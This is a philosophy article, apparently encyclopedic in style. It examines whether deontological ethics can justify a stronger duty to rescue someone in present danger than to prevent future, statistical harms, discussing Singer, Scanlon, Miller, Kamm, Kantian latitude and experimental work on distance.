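# Rescue from Present Peril and Prevention of Future Threats in Deontological Ethics

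## What separates a rescue from a prevention

The duty to rescue is the moral duty to save a person from death or grave harm when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice. Almost everyone accepts it in some form. Many people also believe they have more discretion over whether to help prevent deaths that are years away, may never happen, or will befall someone no one can yet identify. On this view, a passer-by must pull a drowning stranger from the water, but whether she also gives money for swimming lessons is largely up to her.

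Most defenders of the view are deontologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes deontologists as judging choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about, whereas consequentialists judge choices by those results. A deontologist can forbid a surgeon to kill one healthy patient even though the organs would save five others, and can permit people to pursue their own projects when they could do more good by giving them up. That permission leaves room for a moral difference between the drowning stranger and the swimming lessons, but it doesn't explain why the two should differ.

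### The child in the pond and the fence around it

The best-known rescue case comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in to save the child will muddy the walker's clothes, but that is insignificant compared with the child's death, so the walker ought to wade in.

Suppose that rescuing the child ruins the walker's $1,000 suit, and that on another day the walker could spend $1,000 on a fence around the pond. About a thousand children will play nearby over the next ten years. Without the fence, each has a one in a thousand chance of drowning there, and with it none will drown. The fence therefore saves one life on average, the same number as the rescue. But the person who pays for it will never find out how many children would have drowned without it. If the children's risks are independent, there is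 about a 37 percent chance that none would have, about a 37 percent chance that exactly one would have, and about a 26 percent chance that two or more would have.

The drowning child is a rescue case because someone already faces death or grave harm that an agent can avert. The fence is a prevention case because an agent can lower the chance that people will face such harm later. Nearly everyone would condemn a walker who let the child drown to keep her suit dry, but few would condemn her for buying a new suit instead of the fence. The two cases differ in at least six ways.

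| Feature | The drowning child | The pond fence |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence: the shortness of the time before the harm will occur if nobody acts | Minutes | Any day in ten years, or never |
| Proximity: physical nearness of the agent to the victim, the threat or the means of help | A few yards from the child | Perhaps near the pond, but not near the children, some of whom are not yet born |
| Identified victim: a particular person known to be the one who will suffer the harm without help | This child, whatever her name | None. Any victim is a statistical victim, whom nobody can pick out beforehand from the group at risk |
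| High risk to one person | Death is almost certain | One in a thousand for each child |
| Sole helper | Nobody else is there | Parents, neighbors or the town could pay |
| Last chance to act | Yes | No. The fence could go up next month, and someone might still pull a child out later |

These features usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter morally, but some cases have only some of them. When only one radio operator picks up a distress call from a yacht two hundred miles away, death is imminent, the victim is known and no one else can help, but the victim is not nearby. A woman who has swallowed a slow poison that will kill her in five years unless she takes the antidote today is at very high risk and at her last chance, but her death is not imminent. If there is a crowd on the bank of the pond, the rescuer is no longer the only person who can help, but the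 other features remain. A night watchman who works alone beside a boiler with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding can be identified in advance as the only person it could kill, but his risk is no higher than that of a child near the unfenced pond.

Writers even define the word "rescue" by different features. The bioethicists Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, use it for averting threats of "near-certain, serious harm". That definition depends on the size of the risk, so it would cover the poisoned woman as easily as the drowning child. They doubt that nearness and a known victim can mark the boundary of the duty, because visitors to Calcutta meet malnourished children face to face, yet most people regard giving to those children as charity. Still, a known victim strongly affects public feeling. In 1987 a seven-year-old in Oregon, Coby Howard, died of leukemia after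 Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, had refused him a bone marrow transplant. The story was widely televised, and the outrage helped bring about a reform of the state's health plan. The legislature nevertheless chose to extend basic coverage to many people rather than pay for costly procedures for a few.

Singer's example is also unusually simple. Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, points out that the child is not to blame for being in the water, that no other children are around to jump in and wait for help, and that she will presumably go home to a happy life. A fair comparison needs equally favorable assumptions about the fence, since a fence that made parents careless at the next pond would save fewer lives than it seems to. Hurka (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, notes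 a further difference when comparing the pond with famine relief. People usually imagine the drowning child as a one-off, whereas after one famine victim there is always another whose plight creates the same demand. There is likewise always another unfenced pond, so no assumption about a single fence can remove this difference.

### Two principles that cover both cases

Singer wrote in November 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. He used the example of a child drowning in a pond to support a general principle. The stronger version says that anyone who can prevent something bad ought to do so unless it means sacrificing something "of comparable moral importance". The weaker version applies only to preventing "something very bad", and excuses anyone who would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Singer prefers the stronger version,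 but argues that even the weaker one implies that people who buy clothes merely to look well dressed ought to have given the money away.

Two of the six features, distance and the presence of other helpers, can be ruled out quickly. Singer argues that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality cannot count a person for less because she is far away. Nearness might matter indirectly, if it let a helper judge needs better or deliver help more reliably, but by 1971 relief workers in the field had removed most of that advantage. The walker is also no less obliged to save the child because other people are standing around the pond doing nothing. Singer also considers a donor who reasons that £5 is all anyone owes, because £5 from everyone would be enough. That conclusion would hold if everyone did give £5, but not everyone does.

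The refugees, however, were already in danger, so the comparison between Bengal and the pond varies distance and the number of helpers but barely tests whether time or the size of each person's risk matters. Someone who buys the fence may prevent nothing, since there is a 37 percent chance that nobody would have drowned without it. Singer's principle therefore applies to the fence only if lowering the chance of a death counts as preventing something bad. Singer would almost have to accept that reading, because a principle limited to guaranteed results would not require most donations to famine relief either.

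The other principle comes from T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the main statement of contractualism, the view that an act is right if it accords with principles "for the general regulation of behaviour" that no individual could reasonably reject (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Contractualism"). Scanlon's Rescue Principle holds that it is wrong not to "prevent something very bad from happening, or alleviate someone's dire plight" when one can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Scanlon takes earlier sacrifices into account, so a long series of rescues does not add up to an unlimited demand.

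The first half of Scanlon's Rescue Principle applies to the fence, because a child's drowning is something very bad and the fence prevents it. The words about a dire plight do require somebody already in trouble, but they follow an "or", so a case can qualify without them. Miller complains that the principle therefore misses what is special about meeting a person in danger. Singer's stronger principle requires a helper to give up a good deal more than Scanlon's does, but neither principle distinguishes rescue from prevention. Anyone who thinks that the walker has a stronger duty to rescue the child than to provide the fence has to add something to these principles.

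### Duties with and without a choice

Beneficence, the general duty to promote the good of others, covers the fence as well as acts like visiting a lonely neighbor. Deontologists often treat it as an imperfect duty. A perfect duty specifies what a person must do, when, and for whom. For example, someone who borrowed $50 from a friend until Tuesday must repay that friend on Tuesday. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves some choice, called latitude, about how and when to serve it. A donor may therefore support a hospital this year and a school the next.

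In *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, Bauhn (2011) compares how Kant and Mill describe the choice an imperfect duty leaves us. Kant writes of "a latitude for doing more or less", which concerns the amount of help, while Mill calls a duty imperfect when "the particular occasions of performing it are left to our choice", which concerns the timing. On Hurka's reading, Kant's latitude also covers timing, since a person may do nothing for others today if she does a reasonable amount over the years.

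This latitude makes sense for paying for the fence, but much less sense for saving the child. If saving her were one more occasion for beneficence, a walker who had given generously last week could walk on. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan, whom Bauhn quotes, denies that anyone has "moral leeway" of that kind beside an accident victim whom no one else can help. Hurka observes that latitude by itself could also permit a person to refuse help that would cost her nothing. Some defenders reply that whoever refuses costless help has never really adopted the end of helping others. That reply makes cost the excuse, so it would excuse refusing to save the child as readily as refusing to pay for the fence, as long as the suit and the fence have the same price.

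### Claims and risks

Contractualists compare claims. A claim is one person's moral demand for help, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose or gain. In the pond case, the child's claim to her life is clearly stronger than the walker's claim to a dry suit.

The fence case involves a thousand children, and the result depends on whether their claims may be combined. Aggregation means adding different people's claims together, so that many weak claims can outweigh a strong one. It would justify letting someone die to cure a large enough number of headaches. Partial aggregation allows weaker claims to count together against a stronger one only if they are strong enough to be relevant to it. On that view, a thousand people's claims to avoid losing a leg might outweigh one person's claim to avoid death, but no number of headaches could.

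The difference between a rescue and a prevention also depends on when one measures people's claims. On the ex ante view, each person's claim reflects her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so each child near the pond has a claim to be free of a one-in-a-thousand risk. On the ex post view, claims reflect what people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever they turn out to be. If a child would drown without the fence, that child has a claim against death, just like the child already in the water. On the ex ante view, the case for the fence rests on a thousand weak claims, which approach the strength of the drowning child's claim only if one may add them together. On the ex post view, there is a full-strength claim in any outcome where someone drowns, without adding claims together, but one must still allow for the outcomes in which no one drowns. Steuwer describes this opposition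 between prospects and outcomes as the usual way to frame the contractualist debate about risk, but thinks the framing is unhelpful.

### Three questions about priority, cost and strictness

People who say that rescue matters more than prevention may have any of three questions in mind, and answering one does little to answer the others.

They may mean that rescue duties are stricter in that they leave less latitude. The walker cannot skip this child and save a different one next week, but instead of fencing this pond she could perhaps fence another or pay for vaccines.

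Another question is whether a rescue can demand a greater sacrifice than prevention can. Rulli and Millum call how much a duty demands its force, and distinguish this from its scope, the range of cases to which it applies. They mention a man who can save a child on a railroad track only by pushing his expensive sports car into the path of the train. Many people think he must do it, though most of them would ask him to spend far less on fences. Bauhn holds that no one has to accept the total and permanent loss of a basic capacity, such as sight or the use of her limbs, to save a stranger, but that an opera singer cannot refuse to get wet because she might catch a cold. A duty can also be strict without demanding much, since the walker might have no choice about whether to help and still owe the child no more than the price of a suit.

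Rescue and prevention may also differ in priority when a person cannot do both. Hurka describes someone who meets a drowning child on the way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. Many people think that she should stop for the child, and some philosophers infer that rescue is a separate and stronger duty, because a duty simply to do the most good would require her to save the two. Bauhn raises the number to ten starving people and agrees that she should stop, but only because somebody else might still send the money, while nobody else will save the child. If she were the only person able to save the ten, Bauhn thinks she should leave the child and save them. The case is therefore weaker evidence that imminence or proximity matters than it first appears, because it also changes the number of possible helpers, which is the deciding factor for Bauhn. A test of imminence would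 need a preventive measure, such as a fence, that only she could ever pay for, and only today.

The answers can also differ in whether they favor rescue. Someone might hold that the walker must save the child and need not buy the fence, but still think that if she can do either but not both, she should do whichever saves more lives.

Philosophers take four competing positions on these questions. Some treat rescue as a strict duty that a rescuer owes to the particular person she comes upon, who has a right to her help. Kantians start from the latitude that imperfect duties allow and look for the circumstances in which it ends and a general duty to help becomes a duty to help this person now. Some contractualists locate the difference in how much risk each person bears, which gives the drowning child a stronger claim than any one of the thousand children near the unfenced pond. Others reject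 all three views and hold that preventing a death counts for as much as a rescue, and that imminence, nearness and a known victim matter only because of what usually comes with them, such as greater certainty that the help will work.

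## Rescue as a strict duty owed to the person one encounters

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political theorist David Miller argues that someone who comes upon a drowning child has a duty of justice to rescue her. He owes the rescue to that particular child, who has a right to it, and other people may force him to carry it out. Beneficence usually has neither feature. A donor who supports a school does not wrong the hospital she passed over, and nobody may force her to donate.

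Miller illustrates enforcement of the duty to rescue with two people on a beach. A strong swimmer sits watching a bather drown, and the woman near him cannot swim. Miller thinks she may threaten to throw his expensive camera into the sea unless he goes in. If he doesn't take the threat seriously, she may unscrew the lens and throw that in first. Few people would let her threaten a man's property because he refused to buy a fence for a pond, although his town might well tax him for one.

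### Rescues that cost more lives than they save

Miller argues that the duty to rescue differs from a general duty to prevent harm, and he supports this with cases in which a rescue makes things worse overall. In one, a man is hurrying to catch a weekly plane to Africa, where he will direct a famine relief operation that will stall without him. On the way he sees a child drowning. Miller thinks the man must save the child and miss the plane, even if it is certain that more people will die as a result.

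Bauhn would disagree, because he would leave the child if nobody else could save the larger number, and nobody can replace Miller's aid worker. The two philosophers have different intuitions about what to do when the larger number also depends on one person. The famine victims are already in danger, so the case isn't a choice between rescue and prevention. The child differs from them in that the man has come upon her.

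In the other case, Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, is sinking in quicksand and will go on harming people if he survives. Miller thinks a passer-by must pull him out unless Pol Pot is an immediate threat to the people around him, in which case leaving him to sink would be a form of self-defense or defense of others. The exception doesn't cover harm further in the future. Miller therefore ranks the rescue of one man above the prevention of later murders, though he acknowledges that not everyone agrees. His rule is also demanding, because a passer-by who walks on needs the kind of justification a killer would need, even though he has not killed anyone.

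A consequentialist can answer both cases by denying that rescue is a special duty and treating the pull of the nearby victim as a quirk of psychology, as Peter Unger does. A milder consequentialist can say that saving the person in front of us is a good rule of thumb, because the child will certainly drown without help, whereas another relief director might turn up and being rescued might reform the dictator. Miller replies that we still feel obligated to rescue when we stipulate that there is no such uncertainty. That reply works only if we can believe the stipulation, and few people have ever been certain what a relief operation would achieve.

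Some philosophers have instead explained rescue as part of what citizens owe one another, like reporting a fire. Miller objects that a traveler abroad has just as strong a duty to save a stranger as he has at home. He also does not think a rescuer must run greater risks for a compatriot than for a foreigner. If she can save only one, she may prefer the compatriot, but saving either fulfills her duty. Elizabeth Anscombe made the underlying point in 1967 when she argued that the person left behind has no complaint against a rescuer who was busy saving someone else, but that a rescuer who does nothing wrongs both. Even a strict duty can therefore leave a rescuer to choose whom to save when she cannot save everyone.

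Miller complains that Scanlon's Rescue Principle explains why somebody ought to save a victim who is in danger and can be helped at little cost, but not why the duty falls on this particular passer-by. In a British case of 1970, the judge Lord Reid called the connection between two strangers who happen to be in the same place "mere accidental propinquity". He denied that it could create a legal duty, though he allowed that there might be a moral one. A defender of Scanlon could reply that only the passer-by's ability to help at little cost singles him out, and that anyone else with the same ability has the same duty. Miller's complaint will persuade only those who already think that a direct meeting matters, and he more or less says so.

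### Vulnerability, encounter and personal space

Miller agrees with Singer that physical distance has no moral significance in itself. He thinks nearness matters because it usually means that the victim depends on this rescuer alone, that the two meet, and that the victim has entered the rescuer's personal space. Nearness is therefore enough to create the duty, but a distant person might occasionally have the same duty for one of these reasons. Others, including Violetta Igneski, think nearness is not essential to what singles out the rescuer.

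Miller himself offers a case that tests whether distance matters. A drone operator, looking through a remote camera, sees someone in peril whom he could save by steering his drone, and no other drone is in the area. Another case tests whether time matters. A woman has swallowed a slow poison that will kill her in five years, and she is sitting on a bench beside a stranger who is carrying the antidote.

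Miller calls the victim's dependence on one rescuer "unique vulnerability". A rescuer has to learn of the danger and act in time, and usually only someone on the spot can do both. The person the drone operator sees is just as vulnerable to his decision, despite the distance. Miller accepts that including such a case would mean either stretching the word "close" or loosening the link between closeness and duty, and that we might understand the duty more broadly if such cases became common.

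Whether the poisoned woman is uniquely vulnerable depends on how long she has to take the antidote. If it will work at any time in the next five years, she can look for help elsewhere. But if it will work only today, and only the stranger has any, she depends on him as completely as the drowning child depends on the walker, even though her death is still five years off. Time matters to unique vulnerability because a short deadline for preventing a harm usually rules out other helpers, and the deadline can be short even when the harm is distant.

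The second ground is the encounter between two people. The rescuer recognizes someone who needs help, the victim recognizes someone who can give it, and they may exchange words or looks. Miller says it would be "appalling" to turn away at that point merely because helping was inconvenient. This ground is harder to apply to the drone operator. He sees the victim, but she may not know that anybody is watching, and Miller doubts that remote encounters have the same significance as face-to-face ones. The ground applies more easily to the poisoned woman, who can explain her situation and beg for the antidote. If such an encounter creates a duty, it does so whether she will die in five minutes or five years.

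Jeremy Waldron's *Who is My Neighbor?* (2003) and Soran Reader's *Distance, Relationship and Moral Obligation* (2003) also explain the importance of nearness in terms of personal encounter. Waldron asks whether a person is near because of who he is, where he lives or where he happens to be. His title comes from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a stranger whom robbers have left injured. The Samaritan also takes the man to an inn and pays the innkeeper in advance, which Miller considers more than the duty of rescue requires.

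An encounter can't be necessary for the duty, since nobody thinks that a walker may leave an unconscious child to drown because she cannot look back at him. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), treats physical proximity and personal encounter as independent grounds for the duty. On her view, proximity would be enough for the unconscious child, and a drone operator who talked to a victim through a loudspeaker from far away might have a duty because of the encounter.

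The third ground starts from the authority people have over the area around their bodies. We may object when somebody stands too close, and we may arrange our belongings nearby as we like. Miller argues that this authority carries some responsibility. He thinks we shouldn't leave hazards where others may walk, and by extension that we should deal with harm to others that occurs within our space. He recognizes that personal space ordinarily extends only a few paces, whereas a lone swimmer may have to save someone fifty or a hundred yards away. He answers that the space can expand. For example, someone with a stalker can demand that he stay out of the whole area where she can see him, even if he never comes close or threatens her.

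The stalking case shows that people sometimes have rights over a larger area. But if the area grows to fit each emergency, the emergency determines who has a duty, and personal space no longer explains it. The drone operator's space, for example, would have to stretch for miles to reach the victim. The poisoned woman is well inside the stranger's space, but Miller speaks of harm that occurs there, and she will probably die somewhere else. This is the only one of his three grounds on which the delay might count against her, and only because she will get up from the bench. If the stranger is responsible for dangers within his space as well as deaths, she has a right to the antidote on this ground too.

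Miller says the duty arises from proximity "together with the immediate threat of harm". His three grounds are reasons to think proximity matters, but they offer very little support for requiring an immediate threat. Someone who accepts these grounds should probably accept that the poisoned woman has a right to rescue if this is her last chance.

By contrast, nobody has met the child who will drown in an unfenced pond next year, and she isn't in anyone's space. Miller also doesn't think that people must go looking for others to rescue. A man who avoids dangerous places so that he will never have to save anyone is "something of a moral louse", but he doesn't violate anyone's rights. But a person who is already at the scene can't escape the duty by walking away. Miller leaves open whether we owe it to others to learn first aid, which would be a modest duty of prevention.

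### The argument from freedom

A critic may still ask why there isn't a duty to help whenever the harm is severe and helping is only a modest burden, wherever the victim is. Miller answers that there is always a reason to help in these cases, but that turning every such reason into an obligation could greatly restrict a potential helper's freedom. People are rarely close to someone who needs rescuing, so a duty that applies only then is a small burden, and it falls on many different people. Where rescues are likely to be frequent, the job should go to lifeguards or helicopter crews.

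This argument conflicts with the appeal to unique vulnerability in the case of the drone operator. If he spends his days watching a dangerous coast, victims may depend on him alone several times a week, and a duty to rescue them all would leave him little time for anything else. A duty to save the poisoned woman would not restrict freedom this way, because people hardly ever sit beside someone whose only antidote they hold. But a duty to help every neighbor whose smoking or bad wiring might eventually kill her would also take up much of a person's time. With both the operator and the neighbors, the threat to freedom comes from the number of people who need help, not from distance or delay.

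Scanlon's allowance for earlier sacrifices also protects freedom, since it would let a tired donor stop helping whether the next victim was near or far. Miller would need to explain why a limit based on distance is better than a limit on sacrifice, especially for people who live beside dangerous rivers, since a distance limit would give them little relief.

### When other people could help

When five capable people are on the beach, the bather is no longer uniquely vulnerable to any one of them. Miller concludes that the group holds the duty at first, whether the rescue takes several people, takes only one, or would merely burden each person less if they shared it. They must first coordinate, perhaps by drawing straws or without speaking, as when two people each take an oar and a third pushes off the boat. Each person then has a duty of justice to do a fair share. The shares need not be equal,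 since some people swim better than others. But if the rest send one man into the water out of prejudice against people like him, justice doesn't require him to go.

Stephanie Collins argues that strangers cannot jointly hold a duty until they have some way of making decisions as a group, although she thinks they have a duty to organize. Miller replies that it's hard to see why they would have to organize unless they already had a duty to save the bather.

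Suppose that five bathers are drowning, and four of the five people on the beach turn away. The fifth person has saved one bather and could save the rest while still bearing only a reasonable burden. Miller thinks the fifth person has a very strong reason to continue and often a humanitarian duty, by which he means a duty that others cannot ordinarily enforce and that the victims have no right to have fulfilled. The other four bathers can complain only about the people who did nothing. Miller compares the fifth person to someone who borrows a car with a companion and promises to return it undamaged. If they damage it by accident, each owes half the repair bill. If one refuses to pay, the other does not become liable for the full amount, though he may think the owner shouldn't suffer for her generosity.

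A natural objection is that lives matter more than car repairs. Singer's walker must save the child even if others stand idly by, and to the victim, four people who refuse to move might as well not be there. Miller replies that principles of justice set out people's duties on the assumption that others will also comply. He adds that if the fifth man owed all five bathers a rescue from the start, those he left could sue him for their injuries as readily as they could sue the four who refused, a result Miller finds repugnant.

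He supports this with the example of a lifeguard who keeps drinking his beer and eating his sandwich while someone struggles in the water. A person who swims out in his place acts on a humanitarian duty. She may force the lifeguard to do his job if she can, and may demand compensation from him if she has to do it herself, but he has no right to force her. These two people clearly differ, but it's less clear that five bystanders differ in the same way, since none of them was hired as a lifeguard.

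Miller's treatment of a hostile crowd adds to the doubt. He says that if the other bystanders want the bathers to drown, a well-meaning rescuer should regard those bystanders as obstacles, or perhaps as tools, and that dividing the work fairly is no longer relevant. The rescuer then seems to be the only person who holds the duty, so all five bathers would have a right to his help. It would be strange if their right were stronger when the others hated them than when the others couldn't be bothered to help, even though the danger and the burden of rescue were the same.

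On either view, the fifth man should usually swim out again. The views differ on whether anyone may force him to, and Miller isn't certain even about that. If a powerful non-swimmer cannot get the lifeguard to move, Miller thinks it might be permissible to force a bystander into the water, provided the burden on her is minimal and the benefit very great.

The number of possible helpers matters more to prevention than to rescue, because the harm may be years away and almost anyone might act before it occurs. On Miller's account, we cannot say what parents, neighbors or the town each owe as a matter of justice until we know how they should divide the cost of the pond fence. He says much the same about global poverty, where there are millions of potential helpers.

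### Kamm's case for distance itself

Unlike Singer and Miller, the philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that nearness can strengthen a duty to help even when nothing else changes. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of course notes on moral psychology, reconstructs her argument from *Intricate Ethics* (2007), beginning with two cases.

In Near Alone, a traveler in a foreign country walks past a pond and sees many children drowning. Nobody else sees them. She can save one by putting the $500 she is carrying into a machine that is certain to scoop the child out. In Far Alone, she alone knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and the same payment is also certain to save one of them. The pair is a better test than comparing the pond with famine relief, because it holds fixed the cost, the chance of success, the number of helpers and the foreignness of the victims. Kamm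 thinks the traveler has a stronger obligation to pay in Near Alone.

The cases still differ in that only the traveler in Near Alone can see the children, so Kamm also considers versions in which the need is equally striking in both places. She still finds the obligation stronger when the children are near. But she doesn't think intuitions about cases are enough without a theory that explains why distance should matter.

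Kamm's explanation starts from the agent's prerogative, the permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial point of view. This permission allows the traveler to keep money for her holiday that would do more good elsewhere. Someone who uses it acts from her own perspective on the world. Kamm raises the possibility, but does not claim, that this perspective also brings a duty to take care of what is associated with her, including the area near her or near her means of helping.

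Miller accepts the prerogative but doubts that it can explain a special concern for what happens nearby. If the duty comes from using the prerogative, a person who never favored herself would not acquire the duty, and she would owe the nearby child no more than the distant one. Nearness would then matter only for people who favor themselves, which is a weaker conclusion than Kamm seemed to want from her two cases. It is also unclear why a person's perspective should be tied to a region of space, since her friends and her work are at least as closely associated with her as a pond she is passing.

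In *Obligations of Nearness*, Francesco Orsi (2008) objects to the structure of Kamm's position, using Jonathan Dancy's distinction between the roles a fact can play in relation to a reason. A fact can directly favor an action, as the child's danger favors wading in. It can enable something else to favor the action, as the walker's ability to reach her does. Or it can strengthen an existing reason, as a promise to watch the child might. If nearness directly favored helping, a nearby agent would have a special reason that distant agents lacked, and Orsi denies that there is one. He also denies that nearness strengthens the ordinary duty to aid strangers whenever they are close.

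Comparing Near Alone with Far Alone can't show which role nearness plays, even if our verdicts about the two cases differ. Nearness might still matter by enabling a person to help, as swimming ability does, but it would then stop mattering once a distant person could help equally well, as Kamm stipulates in Far Alone.

Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, also argues that philosophers define distance too narrowly, because they ask only how far the agent is from the stranger who needs help. The agent might also be close to a threat whose victim is far away, or her means of helping might be near the victim while she is far from both. Kamm imagines people whose arms could stretch from one side of India to the other. Miller distrusts the example because such arms would transform our understanding of what people can do and are responsible for. But the drone operator in his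 own case has something very like them, and Kamm's wider notion of nearness explains the operator's duty without adjustment.

Kamm argues that anyone who denies the importance of distance has to give up a whole range of intuitions, including the belief that people have a greater responsibility for threats near them or near the instruments they control. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Intricate Ethics* describes this point as notably original. A pond at the end of someone's garden is a nearby threat long before any child falls in. If Kamm is right, the owner may have a stronger duty to fence that pond than one in another country, but the reason for it would apply to preventing a death as well as to rescuing someone.

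### Experiments on nearness and the power to help

Kamm's argument depends partly on distance being what makes people judge the near and far cases differently. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested this in a series of experiments. *Spatial Distance, Availability of Means, and Moral Obligation Judgments* (Nagel and Waldmann 2013) describes one from their earlier work, in which a thief is about to rob someone in a public square. One onlooker stands beside the victim and another is across the square. When the onlookers had to walk over to give a warning, participants thought the nearer one had a stronger obligation. When both could send a text message, the difference disappeared.

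*Singer vs Kamm on Distance* also tested Kamm's own cases and reports that people may indeed feel slightly more obligated in Near Alone than in Far Alone. The difference appeared to come from how directly the agent learned of the suffering, and once that was equal, distance had no further effect.

Two further experiments tested Kamm's suggestion about means that are close to the victim. In the first, 183 British participants read about two men, on opposite sides of a canal, who could each try to save a drowning person with a stick. Each man's stick was either at the water's edge, near the victim, or beside the man, some way from the water. To vary the chance of success separately, the researchers made a stick at the edge either sturdy or brittle, and a stick beside the man either light enough to carry to the water in time or very heavy. Each participant saw one of the six possible pairings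 of these four kinds of helper and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly each man should risk his life to attempt the rescue.

If both men had the same chance of success, the position of the stick made no significant difference (p = 0.36). If the sticks were in the same position but the chances differed, participants assigned a stronger obligation to the man who was more likely to succeed, a fairly large effect of 0.64 standard deviations. When the man with the distant stick had the better chance, they rated his obligation 0.81 standard deviations stronger. But ratings didn't differ significantly between groups in which both men had good chances and groups in which both had poor ones. People seem to have noticed the odds mainly when they could compare one man's with the other's.

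In the second experiment, 212 British participants considered £10 donations to save Haitian children from a deadly disease. Nagel and Waldmann made every donation equally effective and varied whether the donor's money was in Haiti or in Britain. They also varied whether the donor had chosen to keep it there with the Bank of Haiti, which had branches in both countries, or an international bank had happened to move it there. The money's location made no difference, either between separate groups or when participants compared two donors side by side. The donor's choice of bank had an effect of 0.58 standard deviations between groups, but none in the side-by-side comparison. Apparently this slight personal connection influenced people until they had a chance to think about it.

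These results count against Kamm's explanation of the intuition, since she doubted that other factors that go along with nearness could account for it. But they aren't conclusive, because most pairings in the two experiments had only about 30 participants, so a small effect of distance could have gone undetected. Also, moving the stick to the water's edge brought it closer to the victim but took it farther from its owner, and money in Haiti was similarly far from a British donor. If nearness between an agent and her means also strengthened her obligation, the two effects could have canceled out. In the public square, the onlooker beside the victim was also closer to the thief, so that experiment cannot distinguish nearness to a victim from nearness to a threat, two things that Kamm's later account treats as separate.

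The course notes conclude that the findings damage Singer's argument as well, because people cannot be making a mistake about distance if distance doesn't influence them. The damage to Singer seems smaller, since he can drop the claim that people make this mistake and keep the principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when doing so requires little sacrifice. The findings partly support Miller. The effect of having the power to help fits his point about vulnerability, and the effect of learning about suffering directly fits his point about encounter. The findings don't support the appeal to personal space, since distance made no difference once the other factors were equal.

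Even the effect of direct encounter may have more to do with blame than with duty. In *Fellow Strangers*, Hartford (2021) distinguishes whether an act is wrong from how much blame the agent deserves for it. She uses an account on which blame depends on how much concern for others the agent's conduct reveals. Ignoring an email that asks for $50 to save a child in Yemen could be just as wrong as leaving a child to drown in a pond, yet reveal less indifference. Similarly, wealthy people in poor countries who say they are doing nothing worse than equally wealthy people abroad might be right about the wrongness of their conduct, but still deserve more blame for ignoring the hunger around them.

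This would explain why Miller finds it appalling to walk away from a drowning person. But a person can deserve severe blame for failing in a duty that nobody may enforce, so Miller's reaction doesn't establish that the victim has a right to rescue. Miller needs a reason to think that the swimmer on the beach owes the bather something he doesn't owe the child in Yemen. Otherwise, the non-swimmer would be equally entitled to throw the swimmer's camera into the sea for ignoring the email.

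## Kantian accounts: when the freedom to choose whom to help runs out

Many Kantians agree with Miller that the walker must wade in to save a drowning child, but they deny that the child has a right to her help. They need another reason because Kant treated helping others as an imperfect duty. If that duty lets the walker choose when to help, they must explain why she may not leave this child in the pond and help somebody else tomorrow.

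### What Kant's test rules out

The difficulty begins with Kant's test for duties, which asks whether a person's maxim, the principle on which she proposes to act, could be a law that everyone followed. Some maxims fail because such a world is inconceivable. If everyone made false promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise, and a false one would gain nothing. Maxims like this violate perfect duties. A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, but a person cannot consistently will it, because she will sometimes need help herself. The maxim of never helping therefore violates an imperfect duty.

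That rules out very little. Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, point out that even a maxim of helping others once in a lifetime seems to pass the test, since people in a world where everyone followed it would still have some hope of help. A walker who leaves the child but helps a neighbor tomorrow does much better than that.

Sticker (2019), in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*, makes the problem harder by imagining two people who ignore the drowning child for moral reasons. One plays a dirge on her violin because she needs the practice, and Kant thinks we also have an imperfect duty to develop our talents. The other leaves to help a friend move a piano. The violinist doesn't enjoy playing, and the piano mover would rather be at home watching Netflix, so a Kantian can't solve the problem just by telling people to put duty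 before pleasure.

### How much choice Kant allowed

Thomas Hill, whom Stohr (2011) discusses in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, observes that even perfect duties leave some choice. Someone who owes a friend $50, for example, may pay in cash or by check. Hill thinks an imperfect duty gives a person the further freedom to decline to help on a particular occasion simply because she would rather do something else, as long as she is ready to help on other occasions.

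Scholars call this the latitudinal reading of Kant. On the opposing, rigorist reading, only another duty can excuse a person from helping when she can. Pauline Kleingeld, a rigorist, allows a student to put charitable work aside while she prepares for exams, because studying develops her talents, but holds that she must stop studying to help an injured hiker. Jens Timmermann allows a donor to choose between two effective charities, but not to keep the money.

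Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends the latitudinal reading against both of them. Much of the dispute concerns one sentence in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant says that a wide duty gives no permission to make exceptions, but only permission "to limit one maxim of duty by another", such as love of one's neighbor by love of one's parents. Galvin takes the sentence to mean that a person can decline to help without abandoning her commitment to helping, and he treats a conflict with another duty as one example of this. He argues that Kant would have used the word "only" if he had meant to exclude other excuses. But the sentence does contain "only", in both German and English, so the rigorists' reading seems more natural.

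Other passages in Kant support Galvin's view better. In the *Groundwork*, Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination, which suggests that imperfect duties do allow some. In notes from his lectures, Kant mentions ignoring "a case of distress that I had no obligation to relieve", and says it is morally indifferent what he eats so long as it agrees with him. It's hard to see how a rigorist could accept this, because an affluent person can nearly always do some good for someone instead of pleasing herself. However, an unpublished draft by Kant appears to require as much help as circumstances permit. Galvin admits that this is very difficult to reconcile with his view, but notes that Kant left the passage out of the published version.

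Formosa and Sticker take a middle position. They argue that a person's own permissible aims are among those everyone morally ought to value, so she may favor them without making an exception to duty, provided she isn't indifferent to other people.

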